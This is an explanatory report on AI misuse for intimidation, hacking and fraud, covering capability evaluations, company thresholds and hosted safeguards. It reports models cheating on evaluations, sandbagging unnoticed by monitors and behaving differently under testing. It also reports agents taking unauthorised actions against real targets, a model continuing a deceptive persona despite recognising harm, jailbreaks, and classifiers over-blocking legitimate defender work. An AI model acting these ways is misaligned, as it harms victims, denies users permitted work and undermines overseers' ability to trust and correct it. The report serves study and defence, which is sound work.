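Posetti and colleagues define online violence more broadly, to include targeted surveillance itself. This suits a survey, because victims can report what happened to them but rarely know why. For judging misuse, however, the definition would group spying that officials want to hide with spying that they want people to fear.

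By the narrower test, Lakana 360 is so far a preparation for intimidation, because there is no public evidence that Malian officials wanted people to know about it. Anthropic's report has probably made it better known. Malians who learn of the platform still have good reason to be afraid, given how the security services treat critics.

AI also makes this kind of fear more reasonable. If an analyst could review 50 phone numbers a day, reviewing 25 million numbers once would take 500,000 working days, or more than 2,000 people for a year. An ordinary person could fairly assume that nobody was listening, but this is a much less safe assumption once software can write a file on any number an officer enters.

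People's fear depends on how much surveillance they believe there is. A government might therefore silence them just as effectively with a system that works badly, or with one it has only announced. For this form of intimidation, a test of the AI's actual capabilities would be a poor guide to the harm.

### What nobody has measured

Few standard tests of AI systems cover intimidation, and researchers can't ethically frighten volunteers into silence. The skills involved are also hard to identify as dangerous on their own, since summarising 100 posts by a government's critics is the same task whether a police bureau or a historian requests it.

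The closest tests come from research on weapons. Anthropic has developed evaluations of military targeting that include locating people from fragments of information, and reports that models are making consistent progress on simulated tasks. These evaluations cover part of finding someone, but not whether a threat would succeed.

Case files are incomplete because the state operators in several cases also used models that no outside company could monitor. No public source compares the same office with and without AI. Figures for how many people each officer watched and approached would be more informative than the number of reports an office produced.

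Surveys could fairly easily fill some of the remaining gaps. They could ask victims of fabricated images whether anyone had used the images to threaten them, which would connect the UNICEF and Australian results. Asking comparable groups the same questions every year would show whether the crime was growing.

### Labour and the power to punish

The first premise, that AI systems can do the work, is well supported for the computer tasks in intimidation. In real operations, AI systems have profiled targets, translated conversations, built surveillance software and written threats tailored to particular victims. Intimidation is also less demanding than a difficult intrusion, because a police force can tolerate many mistaken files. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, so less capable systems were already sufficient.

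The second premise, that skilled labour is the limit, holds less consistently. China's security services had plenty of staff and were intimidating critics abroad before they used AI, so a shortage of labour mainly protected people they considered unimportant. Labour limited the Malian consultant and the criminal who extorted 17 organisations more, because each did work that would normally take a team. Blackmailers who use fabricated images lacked compromising material rather than labour.

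AI is likely to add most to intimidation by governments that already detain their critics but have lacked the analysts and engineers to watch more than a few of them. These governments can already carry out their threats, a power that AI doesn't give anyone. If a secret police force arrests a handful of people, the rest will take its warnings seriously, but a stranger who threatens 10,000 people with arrest will frighten few of them.

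## Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when testers push it to perform at its best. A developer can run one before releasing a model, whereas case files cover only misuse that somebody noticed, after the harm was done. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend such tests before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance.

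### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluation for misuse ideally has five steps:

1. Write a threat model, stating who would cause which harm and how.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the steps that now stop most people who would like to cause that harm.
3. Design harmless tasks that stand in for those steps.
4. Get the best performance out of the model, with good tools, a large budget and no safeguards. Researchers call this elicitation.
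5. Compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards.

Developers publish much of this work in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a scenario in which attackers break into international financial systems and cause billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI considers how far the model reduces the skill, time and money attackers would need to find unknown flaws, write reliable exploits and keep an intrusion going. To approximate the search for unknown flaws, OpenAI had the model attack a widely used browser in a laboratory. The model could search the web and direct up to 64 subordinate agents. OpenAI used the result, along with many others, to judge whether the model reached its highest threshold for cyber ability.

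Each step can go wrong. A threat model, for example, can leave out the most common crimes. OpenAI's other two catastrophic scenarios are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system and the disruption of critical infrastructure. But Britain's NCSC found that attackers in late 2026 were exploiting old, familiar weaknesses. A model that is no help in any of OpenAI's scenarios could still help with most of the break-ins now taking place.

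Testers can also measure a skill that isn't what limits criminals. If thieves already steal more data than they can sell, a model that finds software flaws faster will add little to their income, even if it scores well on the test.

A stand-in task may contain a shortcut its designers overlooked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding of cheating in all its cyber evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study tried workarounds or actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. If graders miss the cheating, the score overstates the skill the task was meant to measure. The cheating is still informative because a real attacker would also take any route that worked.

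Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The institute has shown that raising the limit on computing power changes both agents' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Refusals also lower scores if testers leave the safeguards on. A model may also not use its full ability. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Models often suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

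Strong elicitation carries a risk of its own. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. The agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The theft of data from Hugging Face that summer also began with agents taking a cyber test, this one at OpenAI. The current version of that test keeps the agents offline, which is safer but deprives them of information and tools that a criminal would have.

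### Puzzles and known flaws

The simplest tests of hacking are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the AI Security Institute's set of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete a task at the expert level. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, succeeded at that level 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

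The institute also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though two models are too few to establish a new one.

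These tasks mostly test one skill at a time, and the best models now solve so many of them that the scores no longer show which of these models is more capable. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag set for this reason.

A more realistic test is to give a model a known flaw in real software and ask for a working exploit. ExploitBench does this with 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts succeeds, so the score reflects what a persistent attacker could do rather than how reliable the model is.

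GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model could have learned about the tested flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a second test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did much better on these 20 flaws than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a further test, the model has to work out how privately written programs behave without seeing their source code. With four tries at each challenge, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Much of the improvement must be real, because memorization can't easily explain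 that gap.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In the AI Security Institute's range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a small, weakly defended company network and needs 32 steps to take it over. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

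The institute gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. But the range had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results from a much harder range. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many cyber defence best practices, and its designers did not plant a way in.

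| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

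GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on this network at about 74%. But the runs all used the same network, so they are little evidence of how the rate would vary between companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a set-up error gave the model a head start, that its cyber safeguards were off, and that no security team was watching.

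Zero Energy's lack of a security team may matter most, because these models seem least able to handle that kind of defence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI. On short, well-defined tasks, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% at simulated network attacks and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% at evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% at evasion, so this ability had hardly improved while the others had. The evasion score is imprecise because the whole set has only 22 tasks, but it fits the NCSC's observation that current agents are noisy.

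### Real software

The most realistic of these tests use current products with no planted flaws. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, grouped by expected difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

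GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at every level below Elite. The experts' difficulty ratings predicted the models' performance poorly, much as with freelance work. It is therefore risky to use the tasks a model has solved to predict which others it can do. There are only seven Elite challenges, so a model with a 20% chance of solving each one would still have about a 20% chance of solving none.

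Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts got a stronger result. They gave GPT-6 Astra an objective and standard research tools and supervised it for safety, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, the model escaped the protections of a widely used browser, though in a version that lacked some of the usual defences. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain greater control of the machine within 12 hours.

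The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the targets, tools and possibly budgets differed. They suggest that GPT-6 Astra can break some very well-protected products when it has enough time and help from other agents, but can't yet do so reliably. Both testers reported the flaws to the products' makers.

### How big a jump Mythos Preview was

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting flaws. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each ability.

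Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit security flaws, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some people had concluded that these two models were equally good. Epoch AI says this was because some early results came from a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and because scores on many of the first benchmarks were too close to the maximum to reveal a gap.

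The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100%. ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, has about 900 challenges and estimates that even a perfect attacker could solve only 60% to 70% of them. Epoch AI therefore counted 65% as a perfect score. A reader unaware of this limit could wrongly conclude that a model scoring 60% was far from the maximum.

Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much harder to interpret, because no public benchmark was difficult enough to measure models' ability to find them. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was about 3.6 times its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, so they were also looking much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

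Two other pieces of evidence suggest that older models were already good at this. The company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, heavily audited software that developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Few flaws may have been left to find in curl, so this result doesn't show that the model would do as badly on other software.

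Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. It can often test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it, which saves people a lot of checking.

Developers can to some extent train the abilities to find and to exploit flaws separately. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at spotting flaws but well behind it at exploiting them, and that Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. This matters for misuse because defenders benefit from a model that finds flaws, while attackers can often do without one. For example, the exploit_agent system that Google described in November worked from published fixes, so it had to write exploits but not find the flaws. More recently, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 met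 or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of those it published.

### Advice on committing fraud

Tests for fraud are less developed. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, February 2026) is one of the most careful attempts. Researchers at the AI Security Institute worked with law enforcement and policy experts to choose three crimes: romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote two questions for each stage.

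The tests included versions for a lone offender with few technical skills, a lone offender with more, and an organised group. Some versions stated the criminal purpose openly, while others gave an innocent reason. Across 14 models, there were 20,088 differently configured tests.

An AI grader scored every response from 1 to 6 on two scales that the experts helped write. Actionability measures how close the response comes to something an offender could use immediately. Information access measures how much it adds to what a web search would provide. The middle row of the table is calculated from the other two rows.

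| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: a refusal, or nothing beyond generic information | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| 3: a draft that needs more work, or information that saves some research | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| 4–6: material ready to use, or detailed guidance | 5.6% | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provided relatively little help with fraud unless someone tried hard to get past their safeguards. This holds for ready-to-use criminal material, but about a third of the responses were more informative than the web search. An average over all the questions also understates what an offender could get, because an offender can keep the best answer and ignore the rest. Two models whose safeguards third parties had removed gave ready-to-use material 22.5% of the time, so the low scores partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

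Mai and colleagues report a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points for the 88.5% figure. That margin covers only chance variation among the responses, not the choice of three crimes and 14 models. The AI grader's actionability scores also matched human experts' scores somewhat less closely than the experts' scores matched one another.

These results seem to contradict the record of real use, in which scam workers relied on ChatGPT every day and AI personas on dating apps sent more than two million messages. They differ mainly because the study measured advice. Experienced scammers already know how to run a romance scam and need help translating, writing friendly messages and keeping up hundreds of conversations. Each of these messages looks harmless on its own, so a model is unlikely to refuse to write it. In the terms used earlier, the study mostly measured depth, while AI has mainly given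 fraudsters speed and scale.

The testing was also deliberately low-effort. The testers fixed their questions in advance, so they couldn't follow up on a useful answer or work around a refusal as a real user would. The study covered only text, not cloned voices, faked faces or autonomous agents, and it predates the strongest models of late 2026. It is good evidence that a beginner who casually asked a chatbot for help with fraud in early 2026 would usually have got little from it. A test better suited to established scammers would measure how many conversations one worker could handle with AI and how many victims paid.

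### From test scores to losses

The cyber results above come from models working alone. They don't measure uplift, which is how much more a particular person can do with the model than with their best alternative. Testing a model alone can understate uplift for a skilled attacker, who could steer it away from dead ends, which OpenAI's experts were not allowed to do. It can also overstate uplift for a beginner, who would have to set up the tools, get the model to cooperate and recognise when it was wrong.

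A trial that randomly gave some beginners access to AI would directly measure how much it helps them, at least on practice tasks. But as models become more autonomous, such a trial would increasingly measure the same thing as a test of the model alone. Beginners without AI would almost certainly fail to break into a network like Zero Energy, so nearly all of the uplift would depend on whether participants could get an unrestricted model running.

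Estimating losses requires a further calculation. A quantitative risk model splits a crime into steps, estimates the chance of success at each one with and without AI, and multiplies them. In an invented example, a low-skilled group has a 20% chance of getting into a company's network, a 25% chance of then reaching valuable data, a 50% chance of copying it unnoticed and a 40% chance of getting paid. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of the whole crime succeeding is

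0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.01, or 1%.

Suppose that, based on test scores, experts think AI would raise the chance of getting in to 60% and the chance of reaching the data to 75%. The whole crime would then succeed 9% of the time. With 1,000 attempts a year and an average loss of $200,000, expected annual losses would rise from $2 million to $18 million. Even if AI made both steps certain to succeed, the whole crime would succeed only 20% of the time, because the group's chances of copying the data unnoticed and getting paid would be unchanged. Once a model does very well on the steps that tests cover, the estimate depends mostly on the steps they don't cover.

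Errors also multiply. If the experts' figures for the two steps with AI were both double the true values, the true chance of success would be 2.25% rather than 9%, and the estimate of losses would be four times too high. The weakest part of such a model is usually the conversion of a test score into a chance of success against a real victim, which depends largely on expert judgement.

### Company thresholds

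OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber ability, High and Critical. Broadly, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a larger scale. It is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

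OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability in February 2026. It also gave GPT-5.6 Sol and two related models this rating. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early tests of GPT-6 Astra, the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical, and the AI Security Institute considers its Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's view of both models.

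Whether GPT-6 Astra literally meets the definition of Critical is debatable. OpenAI's main public evidence for success against hardened products is one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many" systems, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI has published few details of the attacks, and a threshold is meant to trigger precautions before the evidence is conclusive. Treating an uncertain case as Critical delays the company somewhat and inconveniences honest customers.

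Google DeepMind's threshold depends more directly on harm. Its 2025 framework set a critical level for models that give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This is closer to misuse potential but harder to test, because the company has to estimate what attackers would do with the help. The company's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, did not reach this level. Epoch AI lists the model's score as 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. GPT-6 Astra later averaged 59%.

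Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no level that would automatically require stronger safeguards. The company still limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Without a fixed threshold, Anthropic could respond to evidence its policy had not anticipated, but outsiders had no published standard for checking the decision.

Capability evaluations mostly don't cover fraud and intimidation. The three categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI does test whether its models refuse to help with fraud, but this doesn't measure how much they could contribute to the crime. The closest thing to a threshold is the one for harmful manipulation that Google DeepMind added in September 2025, which covers models that can substantially change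 people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. But a model could help a scam company a great deal just by translating, without being unusually manipulative.

One reason for the gap is that companies designed these frameworks for catastrophes. Yet the fraud losses Americans reported to the FBI for 2025 were on the same scale as the multibillion-dollar financial intrusion in OpenAI's threat model. A threshold for fraud would also be hard to write, because fraud relies on abilities that every developer wants its models to have, such as fluent translation and friendly conversation. A company could instead set a threshold for the results of a trial, such as how many convincing conversations one person can sustain with the model's help.

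### What follows from a failure or a pass

A model that fails a test can still be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but OpenAI reports that it can find flaws and write parts of exploits, which a skilled attacker could put together. Attackers can also choose much easier targets than Zero Energy. In the cases Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers did serious damage without using the company's strongest models.

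A failure is more reassuring if the testers had at least as much time, money and skill as a real attacker, and if the model also failed easier versions of the task. Even then, the same model might succeed after more training, with a better scaffold or on a larger budget. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, another of the AI Security Institute's ranges, in the first published tests. A later version with the same name completed it in three of ten attempts.

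A model's passing a capability evaluation does not show that harm will follow. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. A test measures at most the chance that an attack succeeds under test conditions, which is only one of the factors that determine expected losses.

Defenders can use the same ability. When GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws during its evaluation, OpenAI had it write reports and patches for the browser and the operating system.

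## Safeguards on hosted systems

The same ability can serve attackers and defenders, so a developer who finds it in a model often tries to control who can use it rather than withhold the model from everyone. This is possible only while the model is hosted. Shah and colleagues divide the main safeguards into deployment mitigations, which stop people from getting dangerous help through the normal interface, and security mitigations, which stop them from stealing the model and running it themselves.

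### How the layers work

The most familiar layer is trained refusal. After a model's main training, the developer trains it further to refuse harmful requests. This works only if the model recognises the harm, and users look for ways of asking, known as jailbreaks, that bypass this safeguard.

It would be better to remove the dangerous ability altogether, but Shah and colleagues say this has so far proved technically hard to achieve and may damage useful abilities too much to be practical. Anthropic tried a milder approach with Claude Opus 4.7, experimenting with reducing its cyber abilities specifically, according to ITPro.

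Another layer consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. A classifier estimates how likely each one is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything above a set threshold. Some classifiers use the main model's internal activity as well as the text.

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). The weaker Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, and the user is told. Anthropic argues that an honest user is far better off with an answer from Opus than with a refusal. An attacker also gets whatever help Opus will give, so the safeguard limits the quality of the help but doesn't cut it off.

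Classifiers raise many false alarms because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. A single flag is therefore far too weak a basis for banning someone, but it may justify sending the request to a weaker model or checking what else the account has done.

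An account's whole history provides better evidence of misuse than a single action. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are ten times as likely as other users to behave in a certain way, seeing that behaviour once raises the odds that the user is an attacker only to about 1 in 1,000. Five such signs, if they are independent, raise the odds to about 10 to 1. Real signs are not fully independent, so the odds rise more slowly than this.

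Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts recorded 13,873 actions in their histories, or nearly 17 per account, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. Anthropic bases its risk score on what a user does across its chatbot, programming agent and developer interface. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that investigators also use public information and tips from partners. A tip from OpenAI, for example, led them to a campaign of fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

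Monitoring requires records, which some business customers don't want an AI company to keep. Anthropic offers certain customers zero data retention, meaning it stores none of their requests. According to the company's September 2026 report, the operators of one research platform used a zero-retention service to hide what their users were asking. For Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says that it doesn't train models on this data and that it logs every time a person looks at it.

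This reduces privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns customers that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now "adjacent concepts". Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned compromise in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, some vetted security customers can keep their exemption, which leaves Anthropic with less information about some of the users who face the fewest other restrictions.

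When investigators confirm misuse, they ban the accounts and share what they have learned. After finding the network of fake dating apps, Anthropic alerted the other AI developers whose models the studio was using, and told Apple and Google how the apps evaded app store review. Without such warnings, an operation banned by one developer can keep using other developers' models. Bans often don't last. The operators of the research platform regained access within days, and one person producing fake political news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

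A thief who copied the model's parameters would escape all of these measures. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many people can access the parameters without anyone else's approval. Staff still have to train and test the model, so the company needs to build secure interfaces that let them do this without direct access.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the use of several layers of safeguards "defense in depth". No single layer is perfect, but three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures were unrelated. Layers that check the content of a request tend to miss the same ones, however, because the content of some harmful requests appears harmless.

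### Intent that a single request doesn't reveal

In the dating apps, for example, the studio's standing instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Nothing in a conversation revealed that the studio was selling coins to keep the chat going, or that the user had been promised a real person.

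In a few of the sampled exchanges, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude did identify the harm in its reasoning but went on playing the part. Better training might have prevented those replies, but it would have done little about the other messages, most of which probably gave no clue to the harm. The accounts gave clearer clues than the messages, since nearly all of them were connected to networks that resell access from China. Anthropic often catches such accounts through general checks for abuse, whatever their users are writing about.

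In another case, a user in Russia who said they were a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The goods included German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and drafted requests for quotes in three languages. It also wrote tender documents and helped collect prices for about 40 items per tender.

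A purchasing clerk at any engineering company might make the same requests. Anthropic says this kind of activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. The emails to suppliers hid who would end up with the goods and described the buyer as doing foreign outreach for an unnamed research organisation. The magnetometers were supposedly for civilian biomedical work.

The user was much more open in briefings for the director, which Claude helped write. The briefings acknowledged that European controls blocked direct supply and described how to get the goods to Russia through another country. Reading a briefing alongside the emails made the emails' purpose clear, but a filter that checked one email at a time could not detect it. Even with access to the whole account, Anthropic couldn't confirm that every order was for the Russian government or its defence industry.

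Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about advanced biology, where the same experiment may lead to a medicine or a weapon. It argues that a classifier can't allow beneficial uses while blocking harmful ones if nobody can reliably tell what the user intends. Classifiers face the same problem with dual-use security work.

### Refusals that didn't last

Claude often refused when the harmful purpose was obvious, but a refusal didn't always stop the user. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware and phishing pages, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks. When Claude refused requests from a company selling an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, the company negotiated milder wording and kept building.

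In other cases, the result depended on which part of the job the user requested. Claude refused when two Iranian surveillance units explicitly asked for profiles of people or for propaganda, but many of their requests for software they needed for surveillance got past the safeguards. These requests looked more like ordinary programming, although a tool that profiles thousands of people can do more harm than a single profile.

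Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked inconsistently in the three cases involving Chinese police and state security. The police academy student had to rephrase a request, but in another of these cases Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

Some refusals did reduce the harm. A Russian operator running a propaganda campaign through a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims attributed to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but Claude didn't supply the accusation most likely to get someone arrested or killed.

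A refusal can also alert the developer. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often set off safety monitors, which would make it riskier for an offender to keep asking. But people who defend computer systems set off the same monitors in their work.

### Checking the customer

Verified access is an attempt to solve this problem. The developer offers a model with strong safeguards to everyone, and the same model with fewer safeguards to customers it has vetted. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares this to the rules that require banks to verify who is behind every account.

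When Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public, it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. One of the models it offers, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refuses fewer requests and can look for flaws in a program without its source code, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

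Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the most detailed public rules for such a scheme. Since October 2026, it has had three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
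| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access needs much more, such as an industry accreditation or proof of an established security programme. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

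The main argument for verified access is that it lets a developer be strict with unverified users without depriving all defenders of the model. The developer can rely partly on evidence about who is asking, instead of guessing why from the request alone. A security testing firm with a public record and a contract probably has an honest reason to ask for an exploit, and it has a reputation to lose. If it abuses its access, the developer knows whom to hold responsible.

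But an employee who passes an identity check could later turn to crime, or a thief could take over an approved account. To make theft harder, Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace the digital keys to their accounts at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will also stop allowing long-lived keys in the lowest tier. The higher tiers also require background checks on staff.

People can also lie about who they are. North Korean workers have passed job interviews under false names, and one criminal group in Anthropic's September report used automation to pass identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces. Someone using a false individual identity would get only Defense Access, because the riskier tiers are for organisations with evidence that Anthropic can check independently. A hostile government could probably set up or recruit a genuine company, but that takes more time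 and money than opening another anonymous account.

Verified access works better against hacking than against fraud or intimidation. Few customers need working exploits, so a developer can investigate those who do. But scammers rely on everyday writing and translation, and requiring special approval for these would mean vetting nearly every customer.

### What it costs defenders

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. A request just inside the margin is unlikely to be dangerous, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers is of little use to an attacker. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than for any earlier model and accepted that this would frustrate some users.

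The safeguards have little noticeable effect for most users. Anthropic says the classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. On a test of scientific work at a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

An average over all customers hides the effect on the few who do security work. CovertSwarm, a company that tests clients' defences, writes in *Claude Fable 5* that for people in its business "that 5% is the job". Fortune (2026) reports that users had already complained that Anthropic's filters blocked too much, and quotes Anthropic's Dianne Penn conceding that some benign requests might be blocked at first.

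A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) was studying a worm, a piece of malware that spreads by itself, which targeted users of Claude Code, among others. The writer asked Claude Code to explain how the worm stole users' credentials. Claude Code refused and pointed to the verification programme. A defender needs that explanation to work out what the worm has taken, but a criminal could ask the same question to build a better worm.

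Safeguards can also become stricter quickly. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its classifiers should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The company also warns vetted users that the safeguards may still block work their tier allows.

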